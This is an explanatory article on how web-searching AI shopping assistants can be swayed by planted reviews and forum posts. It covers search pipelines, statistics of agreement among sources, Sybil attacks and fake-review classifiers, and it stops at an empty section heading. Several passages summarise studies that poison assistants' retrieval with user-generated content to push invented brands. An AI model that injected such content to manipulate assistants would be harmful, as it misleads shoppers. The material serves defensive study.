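# Can AI assistants that search the web resist fake agreement about products and services?

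## How online opinions become an assistant's recommendation

An AI assistant that searches the web is a language model connected to a search engine. A person types a question, the system finds relevant web pages, and the model writes an answer from them, usually with links to some of the pages. ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and the Chinese assistants Doubao and Kimi work this way, as do AI Overviews, the generated summaries in Google's search results. Researchers also call such a system an answer engine, which *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) defines as a system that takes a question in ordinary language and returns a written response with citations to web sources.

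Many people now use assistants to choose what to buy. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to US retail sites from AI tools were 91% higher than a year earlier. Assistants base their advice largely on what other people have published about products, such as reviews, forum threads, videos and magazine tests. This gives sellers a reason to publish opinions that seem to come from other people. Planted content is any review, post or page that someone publishes to make an assistant or a reader favour a chosen product. If several planted pages praise the same product, the search results look like agreement among strangers.

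### From a question to a ranked answer

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes what usually happens when someone asks a question like "Which air fryer should I buy?" The system rewrites the question into search queries, a search engine retrieves candidate pages, a ranking component scores them for relevance and credibility, and a language model uses the remaining passages to write an answer with citations.

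The assistant often rewords the user's question before searching. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically turns a question into one or more targeted queries when it uses an outside search provider, and may send more specific ones after seeing the first results. It can also use the person's approximate location and saved memories. Google's guide for website owners describes a similar technique called query fan-out, in which a model generates several related queries and runs them at the same time. The air fryer question might become "best air fryer 2026", "air fryer for a family of four" and "air fryer reddit".

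No planted content enters at this point, but a seller can guess the likely queries and write a page for each. Google's spam policy forbids this when the main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI responses. The seller may not need to guess the queries. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied assistants that run many searches and write a long report, and found that differently worded questions on one topic kept leading them to the same few pages. One assistant retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group that compared products.

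Planted content comes in at retrieval, the step in which a search system selects the pages or excerpts that the model will read. How easily it comes in depends on who can publish on a page. Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, sort pages on that basis. Editorial pages, a class in which they include both licensed media and brands' own sites, require control of the institution behind them. Commercial pages, such as marketplace listings, admit only sellers and hold them to a fixed format. User-generated content is text that any account holder can publish without an editor's approval, as on forums, question-and-answer sites and blog platforms. It is the cheapest place to plant anything, because a search engine retrieves the page on the standing of the site that hosts it. A Reddit thread about air fryers ranks well because it is on Reddit, whoever wrote the comments. (The editorial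 class is less reassuring than its name, since an air fryer maker's own website falls into it.)

Much of the evidence about a comment's origin is lost when an assistant searches the web. A search engine returns each result with a snippet, a short excerpt from the page, which is often all the model sees. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the snippets were about 25 words long, while full Reddit threads typically ran from 2,000 to 19,000 characters. The three open-source agents they tested normally got only the snippet from Reddit, because Reddit blocks the simple requests those agents use to fetch pages. A shopper reading the thread in a browser can open a commenter's profile, check the account's age and other posts, and notice if five accounts praising a product all joined last week. The snippet includes none of this information, and even the full thread shows little about the commenters beyond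 their usernames, because their posting histories are on other pages that the assistant would have to fetch separately.

The assistant then selects from the search results and leaves most of them out of its answer. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, put 117 real shopping questions to several assistants, three times each. In the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI offers to software developers, which shows the full list of results, a search returned about 37 pages on average and the answer cited about three. The consumer version does not show that list, and its citations differed so much from the developer version's that the ratio may not be the same.

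We mostly can't see how commercial products get from the 37 pages to the three, but the open-source agents give an idea of it. One of them, Co-STORM, joins all the text from each page into a single string, joins the strings together, and cuts the result to 1,000 words for each turn of its research. Another, OmniThink, splits pages into pieces of about 1,000 characters and keeps the three that best match each section of its report. Joining texts can erase the boundaries between commenters, so that the text no longer shows how many people wrote it. Cutting them can remove a later reply pointing out that the commenter most enthusiastic about the air fryer works for the manufacturer.

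Last, the model writes the recommendation, ranking the air fryers, giving reasons and attaching citations. The recommendation can sound confident. In the audit by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, ChatGPT stated a preference in the first person in 79% of the answers that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini. A reader cannot tell whether "owners consistently praise it" is based on forty owners or one person with four accounts. Citations don't reliably show which pages shaped the answer. Liu and colleagues point to earlier work showing that retrieval, citation and use are separate stages, so a page can shape an answer without being cited, or be cited but contribute little. The model can also add agreement that no page contained. Luo and Chen found that models claimed community approval for an invented brand that even the planted text did not mention.

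### Fake, paid for, or merely promotional

A fake review is a review that does not report a real customer's own experience, or hides that it was paid for. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the UK, separates the two. Its *Fake reviews* (2025) defines a fake review as one that "purports to be, but is not, based on a person's genuine experience", and treats a "concealed incentivised review", where the experience may be real but the reward is hidden, as a separate offence. Astroturfing is the use of coordinated messages from an interested party, made to look like the independent opinions of many people. A single fake review is not necessarily astroturfing, and a campaign can use forum questions and planted answers instead of reviews.

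Generative engine optimization, or GEO, means shaping web content so that assistants retrieve, cite or recommend it. Writers disagree about whether the term implies deceit. Luo and Chen use it for coordinated efforts to inject fake content into the web, like those Chinese state television exposed in March 2026. Liu and colleagues apply it to any service that aims to raise a client's visibility in AI answers. *What Gets Cited* (2026) uses it for ordinary good practice, and advises companies to state prices and key specifications, keep dates current, back claims with evidence and make independent testing possible. An air fryer maker could do all of this without deceiving anyone. The broad sense is more useful because it allows honesty to be judged case by case.

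A workable test is whether the content misstates who is speaking, what that person experienced, or how many people agree. Some material that its defenders consider harmless fails this test. CUHK Business School's *Can you truly trust AI recommendations?* distinguishes fake reviews from "synthetic content", which companies write for AI systems to pick up, not for consumers. In one of its examples, a brand posts a question on a forum and then recommends itself from a second account. This fails the test whoever the intended audience is, because it presents the brand as two people with no stake in the product.

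Three cases are harder.

A customer receives a free air fryer, uses it for a month and posts a sincere, favourable review. The CMA allows this if the review discloses the gift and bans it if it does not. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) say that its rule on reviews lets a business reward reviewers if it neither states nor implies that the review must be positive or negative. They add that hiding the reward could still break the general law against deceptive practices. Whether such a review is legal therefore depends largely on disclosure, which is easily lost before the review reaches an assistant. FTC staff think readers cannot miss a disclosure in the first line of a review, but a search engine that takes its 25 words from the middle leaves it out.

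A restaurant owner's friend might eat there, like it and write a five-star review without mentioning the friendship. The opinion may be honest. The US rule, which the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025) reproduces in full, has special provisions for reviews that managers solicit from "immediate relatives", but it defines these as a spouse, parent, child or sibling, which leaves out friends. The FTC goes further in its advice to influencers, telling them to disclose any "financial, employment, personal, or family relationship" with a brand. Most people would want to know about the friendship, but nothing in the wording of the review would reveal it.

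A manufacturer may publish "The 10 best air fryers" on its own website and rank its own model first. FTC staff answer "It depends" when asked whether a clear notice of ownership makes such a site lawful. A notice isn't enough if the site explicitly claims to be independent, but if the site only implies independence, the answer depends on the overall impression it gives. Visitors can at least see whose site it is, but an assistant may present the list as another "expert ranking" without saying who published it.

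Google told The Verge that it knows of the tactic and works against it, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Is Aware Of And Warns Against Self-Serving Listicles* (2026). Some evidence suggests that these lists often fail. In *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, the newsletter writer lilyraynyc examined lists by companies that sell to other businesses and found that Google's AI answers cited a list but left its publisher out of the recommendation about 69% of the time. The answers recommended established market leaders instead. Google's systems may discount self-praise, or they may only favour famous names, which would not help a good small company.

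### Scoring a detector

These cases matter for measurement because a detector needs ground truth, meaning labels of which items are fake or genuine, and these labels often depend on facts outside the text. Given labels, researchers mostly report three numbers, including precision, the share of flagged items that are fake, and recall, the share of fake items that the detector flags. If 100 reviews in a collection are fake and a detector flags 80 reviews, of which 60 are fake, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%.

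Outside a laboratory, recall is much harder to measure than precision. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues had this problem in a different task, using a language model to find requests for shopping advice in a large collection of chats. People checked 2,839 of the flagged requests and confirmed 2,528, a precision of 89%. Nobody checked the chats the model didn't flag, so its recall is unknown. A review site that removes suspicious reviews has the same problem, because it can inspect the reviews it removed but has no list of the fake ones it missed.

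The third number, AUC (area under the curve), is the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher suspicion score than a random genuine item. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC does not depend on how common fakes are, so it is convenient for comparing detectors but a poor guide to how well one will perform in use. A detector that catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine reviews has a precision of 89% on a test set that is half fake. Where only one review in 20 is fake, its precision falls to about 30%, so most of the reviews it flags are genuine.

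### Questions without a right answer

An assistant answering a factual question can in principle check a doubtful page against a reference. Liu and colleagues designed their test questions around whether such a check is possible. They asked technical questions with "objectively checkable answers", such as what changed in a particular version of a software package, and product questions with "no single authoritative answer", such as which of two brands of leggings lasts better after 50 washes.

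An assistant can check an air fryer's capacity and wattage, but the best one to buy depends on the size of the household, the kitchen and the budget, as well as on noise and durability, which people learn about mainly by owning one. An assistant therefore needs other people's opinions, even though honest owners will disagree. A planted post that says "quieter than my old one, and the basket still looks new after a year" contradicts no reference work and resembles the evidence a shopper hopes the assistant will find.

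To resist fake agreement, an assistant must keep planted opinions from changing its recommendation without discarding genuine ones. Either is easy to do alone, since an assistant that believes every page discards no genuine opinions, and one that ignores all user-generated content is safe from planted forum posts. Zhang and colleagues found that ignoring user-generated content blocked their attack but made the agents' reports worse. Luo and Chen tried a filter that let a brand through only if it appeared in at least four of the ten retrieved pages. It caught the fake brand in 90% of cases but also discarded, on average, 63% of the legitimate recommendations. Such a rule would usually exclude a new restaurant with a handful of delighted customers.

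Testing the first condition takes care because recommendations change even when nobody interferes. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues repeated a question to ChatGPT, on average only about 18% of all the products named in two answers appeared in both. The true overlap is somewhat higher, since the count treated different spellings of a product's name as different products. Comparing one answer from before planting with one from after therefore can't show whether the planting had an effect. Luo and Chen avoid this problem by inventing brands, which a model would almost never name without planted pages. In 275 control runs with unaltered pages, the invented brand never appeared. The effect of planting is harder to measure for a real but mediocre air fryer, because the assistant might have recommended it anyway. Measuring it requires comparing many answers with and without the planted pages.

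## Theory: when agreement among sources is evidence

Ten favourable reviews of an air fryer are strong evidence if ten owners wrote them independently, but almost worthless if the manufacturer wrote them all. Statisticians, database researchers and computer security researchers worked on versions of this problem long before AI assistants existed. Their results show how fast confidence should grow as more sources agree, and what a reader has to know besides the text of the reviews to judge them.

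### When everyone agrees

Suppose a reviewer praises a good air fryer with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.4, and reviewers judge independently. A favourable review is then twice as likely if the air fryer is good than if it is bad (0.8 / 0.4 = 2). This ratio, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. The ratios of independent reviews multiply, so ten favourable reviews have a combined ratio of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A shopper who began with even odds should then put the odds that the air fryer is good at 1,024 to 1.

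Now allow a 5% chance that the seller planted the whole set, in which case every review is favourable whatever the quality. Unanimous praise for a good air fryer can come about in two ways: the reviews are genuine and all n reviewers happened to like it (0.95 × 0.8ⁿ), or the seller planted them (0.05). The same goes for a bad one, with 0.4 in place of 0.8. The likelihood ratio becomes

(0.95 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.4ⁿ + 0.05).

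| Unanimous reviews (n) | Probability if good | Probability if bad | Likelihood ratio | Ratio if planting were impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.430 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.658 | 0.202 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.361 | 0.060 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 10 | 0.152 | 0.050 | 3.0 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 0.061 | 0.050 | 1.2 | 1,048,576 |

The ratio peaks at five reviews, and ten unanimous reviews are slightly weaker evidence than two, because genuine unanimity gets rarer as reviews accumulate. Even a good air fryer gets ten favourable reviews in a row only 11% of the time, while a planted set is unanimous every time. For a shopper who began with even odds that the air fryer is good, the chance that the set is planted rises from 5% to 24% after five unanimous reviews and to 49% after ten, when the agreement is mostly evidence about whether the seller planted the reviews.

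A few complaints can therefore strengthen the evidence. If planted sets never contain a complaint, eight favourable reviews out of ten give a ratio of 28, far higher than the ratio for ten out of ten. This stops working once sellers learn of it, because adding two lukewarm reviews to a planted set costs very little.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in police line-ups. They assumed that a witness has a 52% chance of picking out a guilty suspect and a 13% chance of picking out an innocent one, but that 1% of line-ups are so badly run that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, the probability of guilt begins to fall after three unanimous identifications and never reaches 95%. They connected this with a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which the Sanhedrin,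 a court of 23 judges in ordinary capital cases, acquitted a defendant if every judge found him guilty.

The air fryer example assumes that sellers of good and bad products are equally likely to plant reviews. Gunn and colleagues point out that when a hidden failure, such as planted reviews, is more common on one side, a long run of agreement becomes evidence for that side. If 8% of bad air fryers and 2% of good ones have planted reviews, 20 unanimous favourable reviews give a ratio of about 0.4, so they count against the product. A simple threshold on agreement doesn't account for any of this. For example, Luo and Chen's four-page filter would accept any seller who got four planted pages into the results.

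### Reports that are partly independent

Reviews can also share only part of their evidence. Ten bloggers may each have cooked with the air fryer but based their noise estimates on the same test by the manufacturer. Suppose the test's error, which all ten share, is typically 3 decibels, and each blogger adds a separate error of typically 4 decibels. Squaring these numbers gives the variances, which add up to 9 + 16 = 25. The correlation between two bloggers' errors, written ρ, is the shared fraction of the total variance, 9/25 = 0.36.

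The variance of an average of m such reports is v(1 + ρ(m − 1))/m, where v is the variance of one report. An average of k independent reports would have a variance of v/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reports that the m correlated ones are worth:

effective number = m / (1 + ρ(m − 1)).

The ten bloggers provide as much evidence as 10 / (1 + 0.36 × 9), or about 2.4, independent bloggers. A hundred would provide as much as 2.7, and no number of them could provide more than 1/ρ, or about 2.8, because averaging cancels the bloggers' own errors but not the manufacturer's error, which they all share.

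*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) shows that the formula is exact if all errors are normally distributed, every report is equally accurate, and every pair of reports is equally correlated. Real sources seldom meet these conditions. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) proposes applying the discount separately to each block of sources with the same author or ancestry, so that independent sources keep their full weight. Wu calls this a heuristic that is exact only when ρ is 0 or 1, and has not tested it on data.

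Praise is more like a yes-or-no report than a measurement in decibels. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives exact values for yes-or-no reports that are each right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source count as 3.0 independent ones if their errors are uncorrelated, 1.70 at a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and 1.0 if they are pure copies. The formula gives 1.88 at 0.3 and 1.36 at 0.6, so it slightly overstates the evidence that agreeing reviews provide.

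A simpler rule is to count each source once, however many reports come from it. This is correct when the reports are pure copies, but otherwise it discards useful evidence. Shao and colleagues gave language models sets of reports, along with the exact degree of dependence between them, and asked for a probability. When reports from the same source erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol answered almost perfectly. When told to count each source once, both did so, discarding good evidence and typically missing the correct probability by about 20 percentage points. The same instruction made a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, less accurate when the reports were independent and more accurate when they were copies.

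An assistant reading product reviews has less information than these models did. It needs to know which reports derive from the same source and how much of that source's error they carry. Estimating the error usually requires past cases with known answers. Even knowing that reports share a source may not be enough. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that language models checking medical claims can recognise that several papers come from one clinical trial and still give them too much credit.

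### Why the text cannot settle it

Bara proves that the content of reports cannot in general reveal whether they have a common origin. The argument starts from a definition of a report that adds nothing. Let Θ be the unknown truth, such as whether the air fryer is good, let R be the reports already read, and let Z be a new one. Z adds nothing if

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0,

where I stands for mutual information, here the amount by which Z reduces the uncertainty about Θ for someone who already has R. Such a report may come from a new author and make its case in new words. Someone who has read the others still has no reason to change their mind. The definition also protects honest repetition, because two word-for-word identical reviews can both count if two owners separately reached the same view.

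A related result is that reports derived only from one piece of evidence cannot together contain more information about the truth than that evidence does. For example, a thousand articles based only on one press release contain no more of this information than the release itself. A second article can still be useful if it includes something from the release that the first left out.

An example with two reviews proves that text alone is not enough to determine how likely a product is to be good. Suppose that good and bad air fryers are equally common, that each review is right 70% of the time, and that both reviews are favourable. If the second reviewer copied the first, the probability that the air fryer is good is 0.70. If the two judged independently, it is 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 0.845. Someone who sees only the reviews sees the same text in both cases, so they have to give the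 same answer. That answer will be off by at least half the gap, about 0.072, in one of the two cases. Answering at random does not help. The problem arises even though the example assumes that the reader knows in advance how accurate the reviews are.

The theorem still allows an answer that is right on average. If half of all such pairs were copies, a reader who knew this could answer 0.75, and about 75% of the air fryers with two favourable reviews would be good. The unanimity example used the 5% chance of planting in the same way. The reader has to get such a rate from somewhere other than these reviews, and sellers can change it by planting more reviews.

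Bara then measured the harm from ignoring common origin, using more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. The model read short memos about fictional companies and estimated each company's quarterly revenue from three figures. A formula then combined the estimates as if they were independent and produced a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. Coverage is the share of cases in which the range does contain it.

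With one report per company, coverage was 0.940, about as intended. With 32 reports drawn from the same memo, it fell to 0.263, because adding reports kept narrowing the range but hardly improved the estimate. Coverage fell because the reports shared a memo, not just because there were more of them. When Bara held the number of reports at 16, coverage was 0.400 if they all came from one memo and 0.927 if each came from a separate memo. With separate memos, the formula did as well as one that accounted for which memo each report came from.

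Even the formula that used the reports' origins had coverage as low as 0.850 where many reports shared a memo, because the model tended to repeat its own mistakes. Its errors in separate readings of the same memo had a correlation of about 0.72. A formula that allowed for this brought coverage back to between 0.940 and 0.953, although Bara decided to test it only after seeing the simpler one fail. An assistant that has several copies of one model read the same page could therefore mistake a repeated error for confirmation. Because formulas did all the combining, the experiment shows the effect of using the wrong formula but doesn't test how assistants themselves respond to several agreeing pages.

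A separate test compared how wording and true origin affected a program's estimate of the number of sources behind a set of reports. Each set of four reports came either from one source or from four. Bara replaced the written explanation in every report with stock text, in either similar or different vocabulary, and the program made its estimate by grouping similar explanations. Across 200 fictional cases, changing the vocabulary moved the estimate by 1.4 sources on average, while going from one true source to four moved it by 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. The program could wrongly merge reports from different sources or wrongly split reports from the same one, and at every similarity threshold at least one of these error rates was about 85% or higher.

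Much of this result follows from the test's design, since the stock text contained no trace of the original memo. In ordinary writing, similar wording can be a useful clue to copying, as Bara accepts. But the test resembles an important case of planted reviews, where a seller has a language model reword one message many times.

Records of where each report came from would help show whether sources are independent, but people who gain from seeming independent have a reason to falsify them. Reports with separate origins can also share an error. For example, two testing laboratories may both overrate an air fryer because they bought their units from the same unusually good batch.

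### Counting people instead of accounts

On a review site or forum, the account name is often the only sign of who wrote a post. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, asked when computers on a network can tell whether two names belong to different parties. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. If no trusted authority checks identities, two newcomers can prove they are distinct only by doing something one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time.

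Douceur proved four limits on such tests. A party with ten times the minimum computing power can pass as ten parties. If the tests do not all take place at once, one party can pass as any number by reusing the same computer for each. Vouching does not help either, because a group of fakes large enough to vouch for one newcomer can vouch for an unlimited number. For example, if a review site trusts any account that five trusted members have endorsed, a seller who controls five trusted accounts can create as many more as it likes. Finally, if existing members do not coordinate when they test newcomers, even a weak party can acquire several identities.

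An assistant that reads a snippet cannot reliably link accounts to people. A site might do this with payment cards or identity documents, so the assistant depends on whatever checks the site made. Even perfect checks would establish only that 50 accounts belong to 50 different people, and the seller could still have paid some of them.

Resnick and Sami (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, instead let anyone open accounts but give new ones almost no influence. Their method suits a system that predicts how much a user will like an item from other people's ratings. When the user later rates the item, the system checks whether each earlier rating moved its prediction closer to the user's rating or further away. An account gains influence if its rating improved the prediction. No account can do more total harm than the good it has already done plus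 a starting allowance of c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts the designers want to withstand and c is the total damage they will accept. An attacker with n accounts can therefore do net damage of at most c.

This protection loses useful information from honest newcomers, because the system largely ignores their first ratings. The amount lost from each newcomer grows with the logarithm of n/c. If c is 1, preparing for a million fake accounts instead of a thousand only about doubles the loss. Resnick and Sami also proved that no system with the same guarantee can avoid a worst-case loss of this order, because a few ratings are not enough to tell an informed person from a lucky guesser. Since this loss keeps growing with n, a system meant to withstand an unlimited number of fakes would have to ignore everyone.

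The approach depends on long-lasting accounts, a long series of ratings, and above all later feedback from the person who received the recommendation. Shopping assistants rarely get that feedback. Someone may buy one air fryer in five years and never tell the assistant how it turned out. The guarantee also measures prediction errors rather than money lost, so a seller might build up influence through honest ratings of cheap items and then use it to give weight to a dishonest rating of an expensive one.

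### Shared mistakes as a sign of copying

Shared mistakes can sometimes show that one source copied another. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) studies websites that list the same facts, such as who wrote a book, and often copy from one another. Two careful sources will agree on many true facts, because each fact has only one true value. They will seldom make the same mistake independently, because there are many ways to be wrong.

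Agreement on a false answer is much stronger evidence of copying than agreement on a true one. Suppose two sources are each wrong 20% of the time, each question has 100 possible wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of its answers. Compared with working independently, copying makes the two sources only 1.2 times as likely to agree on a true answer, but about 400 times as likely to agree on the same false one.

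Finding copiers this way depends on knowing which answers are false, which in turn depends on discounting the copiers. Dong and colleagues therefore estimate who copied whom, recount the votes for each answer, and repeat both steps until the results settle. In their example, five sources state where five researchers work, and two of the sources have copied from another. A simple majority vote gets three of the workplaces wrong. Allowing for copying corrects two of these, and giving more weight to accurate sources corrects the last.

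They also tested the method on 24,364 listings from 877 online bookshops, checking the results for 100 books against the names on the covers. The most common list of authors was right for 71 books. Allowing for copying raised this to 83, and also accounting for each shop's accuracy and similar spellings raised it to 89.

This success is consistent with Bara's theorem, which applies when nothing is known beyond the reports themselves. Dong and colleagues assume that independent sources rarely share a mistake, and they compare sources over many questions that each have one right answer. Reviews often don't meet these conditions. An account with a single review offers almost nothing to compare, and "the best air fryer for a small kitchen" has no single right answer, so agreement about it can't reveal a shared mistake. The method could still work on incidental facts. If six pages that recommend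 an air fryer all give it the same wrong wattage, they probably have a common origin, though it may be innocent, such as a misprint in the manufacturer's specifications.

Fake sources are much harder to catch when they are accurate about everything except the claim they are meant to change. Dong and colleagues simulated adding fake sources to a set of 25 ordinary ones to overturn true answers. Even 1,000 fakes could not change one answer if they copied everything from a single source. Four were enough if the source they copied was right about everything but the targeted answer and they took only 80% of their other answers from it. Overturning five answers this way took more than 700 fakes, but a seller may need to change only one answer. Planted pages can give the correct wattage, capacity and price of every air fryer they mention and mislead the reader only about which one to buy.

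## Experiments on review text: can wording reveal a fake?

The wording of a review might show whether its author ever used the product, even if it cannot show whether several reviews have a common origin. Someone who has never owned an air fryer has to invent the experience, which may leave traces in the text that researchers call linguistic signals. Since 2008, researchers have looked for these signals by training classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new reviews into fake and genuine. Labelling the examples is the main difficulty, because people cannot reliably spot fake reviews by reading them. Researchers have used various substitutes for known fakes, and this choice explains much of the difference between their results.

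### Copied reviews on Amazon

Jindal and Liu (2008), in *Opinion Spam and Analysis*, collected 5.8 million Amazon reviews. They tried to pick out the fakes by reading but couldn't, so they looked for duplicates. For any two reviews, they divided the number of pairs of neighbouring words found in both by the number found in either, and counted the reviews as duplicates if the result was at least 90%. Some duplicates are innocent, as when a customer clicks the submit button twice, so they kept only those that appeared under different accounts or on different products. This left 55,319 reviews, and in 50,869 of them one account had posted the same text about different products.

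They then trained a classifier on reviews of manufactured goods such as electronics, treating 4,488 duplicate reviews as fake and the other 218,514 as genuine. It used 36 features of the review, its author and the product, including the rating, the length and the product's sales rank. With all the features, the AUC was 0.78. With only the text features, such as the share of positive words and of capital letters, it was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Text features did much better on advertisements and other spam that any reader can recognise, with an AUC of 0.90.

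The labels are open to doubt. In *Estimating the Prevalence of Deception in Online Review Communities*, Ott, Cardie and Hancock (2012) object that copying a review does not make it deceptive. The "genuine" group must also have contained fakes that nobody had copied. To check whether their classifier could find more than copies, Jindal and Liu ran it on reviews without duplicates. The 10% it ranked as most suspicious included 44% of the reviews by people who had repeatedly rated one brand well below average. But it ranked unusually favourable reviews as less suspicious than a random ordering would. Jindal and Liu concluded that such reviews are rarely spam, but the classifier may instead have learned little from duplicates about planted praise, the kind of fake a seller would most want an assistant to read.

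### Fake hotel reviews for a dollar each

Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, avoided the labelling problem by commissioning fake reviews. Through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, they paid 400 people a dollar each to write a positive review of one of 20 popular Chicago hotels. The writers saw the hotel's name and website and were asked to imagine that they worked in its marketing department and their boss wanted a realistic customer review. The researchers compared these fakes with 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels. They excluded reviews by first-time reviewers, which they considered more likely to be fake, and matched the two sets by review length.

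Three students each judged 160 of the reviews, half of them fake. They were right 62%, 57% and 53% of the time, and only the best score was significantly better than chance. All three were too trusting, and one called fewer than 12% of the reviews fake. A majority vote of the three was right 58% of the time and caught only 24% of the fakes.

The classifiers did far better. One that used only the proportions of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech reached 73% accuracy. Another reached 77% with LIWC, a program that counts words in 80 categories such as family and positive emotion. A classifier that used individual words reached 88%, and one that combined word pairs with the LIWC categories reached 89.8%. Ott and colleagues tested each classifier on hotels that were not in its training data, so it couldn't succeed by memorising details of particular hotels.

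### How a classifier reaches its verdict

These word-based classifiers treat a review as a collection of n-grams, or runs of n neighbouring words. "Husband" is a 1-gram and "my husband" is a 2-gram. Ott and colleagues used two methods to classify reviews as genuine or fake from their n-grams.

The simpler one, naive Bayes, starts by counting how often each n-gram occurs in the fake and the genuine training reviews. Dividing one frequency by the other gives a likelihood ratio, just like the ratios for favourable reviews of an air fryer. Suppose that "husband" is four times as common in fakes and "luxury" twice as common, while "bathroom" is three times as common in genuine reviews and "small" twice as common. (These numbers are invented.) For a review that contains all four words, the classifier multiplies the ratios:

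4 × 2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1.33.

If half of all reviews are fake, the method labels any review with a result above 1 as fake. Here the probability that the review is fake is only 57%, but a full review of a hundred words usually gives a clearer answer. Multiplying treats each word as separate evidence, so the method can count one clue twice when words tend to occur together.

The other method, a linear support vector machine, gives each n-gram a weight. It multiplies each weight by how prominent the n-gram is in the review, adds the results to a constant, and classifies the review as genuine or fake depending on whether the total is positive or negative. Training sets all the weights together to leave the widest possible gap between genuine and fake reviews.

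The n-grams that pointed most strongly to a fake included "Chicago", "my", "luxury", "Hilton", "vacation" and "my husband". Those that pointed to a genuine review included "location", "floor", "bathroom", "small" and the dollar sign. Ott and colleagues suggest that real guests describe the place, whereas people who have never been there find spatial details hard to invent and write instead about their companions and the reason for the trip. Some of the clues, such as "Chicago" and "Hilton", are specific to these hotel reviews and would not help identify fake reviews of other products, such as air fryers.

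These clues may show ignorance of the hotel more than dishonesty. Li, Ott and colleagues (2014), in *Towards a General Rule for Identifying Deceptive Opinion Spam*, asked 14 hotel employees to write 280 fake reviews, half praising their own hotel and half criticising a competitor. When the employees praised the hotels they knew well, their fakes were rich in spatial detail. A classifier using individual words distinguished genuine reviews from crowd-written fakes with 82% accuracy, and from employees' fakes with 80%. It also distinguished the two kinds of fake with 76% accuracy, so much of what a classifier learns must concern who the writers are. Both kinds of fake exaggerated feeling and used "I" often, although earlier psychological studies had found that liars use "I" less often.

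### Reviews that Yelp filtered out

Yelp hides reviews that its software flags as suspicious, but lets the public read them on a separate list. Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013), in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, used this list as a source of fakes that people had posted for their own reasons. Their data covered 85 hotels and 130 restaurants in Chicago, and Yelp had filtered about 14% of these businesses' reviews.

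A classifier using individual words and word pairs was only 64% to 68% accurate on equal numbers of filtered and unfiltered Yelp reviews. The same program reached 89% on the crowd-written fakes, so its design did not explain the low accuracy. Accuracy was still about 68% when Mukherjee and colleagues kept only four- and five-star reviews of popular hotels, as in the earlier experiment, so the choice of reviews did not explain it either. A classifier trained on the crowd-written fakes and tested on the Yelp reviews was 53% to 55% accurate.

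To explain the gap, they measured how differently the two groups of reviews used words. Let F(w) be the share of all the words in fake reviews that are the word w, let N(w) be its share in genuine reviews, and let M(w) be the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

½ Σ F(w) log₂[F(w)/M(w)] + ½ Σ N(w) log₂[N(w)/M(w)],

where Σ means adding up over all words. It is 0 if both groups use every word equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. It was 0.27 for the crowd-written fakes, but only 0.12 for Yelp's hotel reviews and 0.10 for its restaurant reviews.

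Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that the crowd workers, who had little knowledge of the hotels and little to gain, had faked their reviews poorly. The people Yelp caught wrote much like everyone else, except that they overused a few words such as "us", "price", "nice" and "comfort". Many of their reviews might contain none of these words, which would leave a classifier with little evidence.

But Yelp's filter is not ground truth. Its method is secret, Yelp accepts that it catches some genuine reviews, and nobody knows how many fakes it misses. Wrong labels would also make the two groups look alike, so the low divergence could mean either that the fakers were skilful or that the filter was poor. Mukherjee and colleagues defend the filter partly by pointing out that reviewers whose posts were filtered behaved oddly, for example by posting many reviews in a day. But they also suspect that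 Yelp filters by behaviour, in which case these reviewers would look odd whether or not their reviews were fake.

A classifier that correctly judges 90% of reviews would have a measured accuracy of only 68% if about 27% of the labels were wrong. This rough calculation assumes that label errors are unrelated to the wording. If a share e of the labels is wrong, measured accuracy is 0.9(1 − e) + 0.1e, or 0.9 − 0.8e. It is conceivable that e is as high as 27%, for example if 45% of the filtered reviews were genuine and 10% of the unfiltered ones were fake.

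Even so, wrong labels can't easily explain the poor results of the classifier trained on crowd-written fakes. If real-world fakes read like those, it should have scored about 68% on Yelp's labels too, but it never got above 55%. Crowd-written fakes seem to be a poor model of what Yelp filters. Few studies can settle such questions because most have no verified set of real-world fake reviews to test against, as Fornaciari, Cagnina and Rosso note in *Fake Opinion Detection*.

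### Other products and languages

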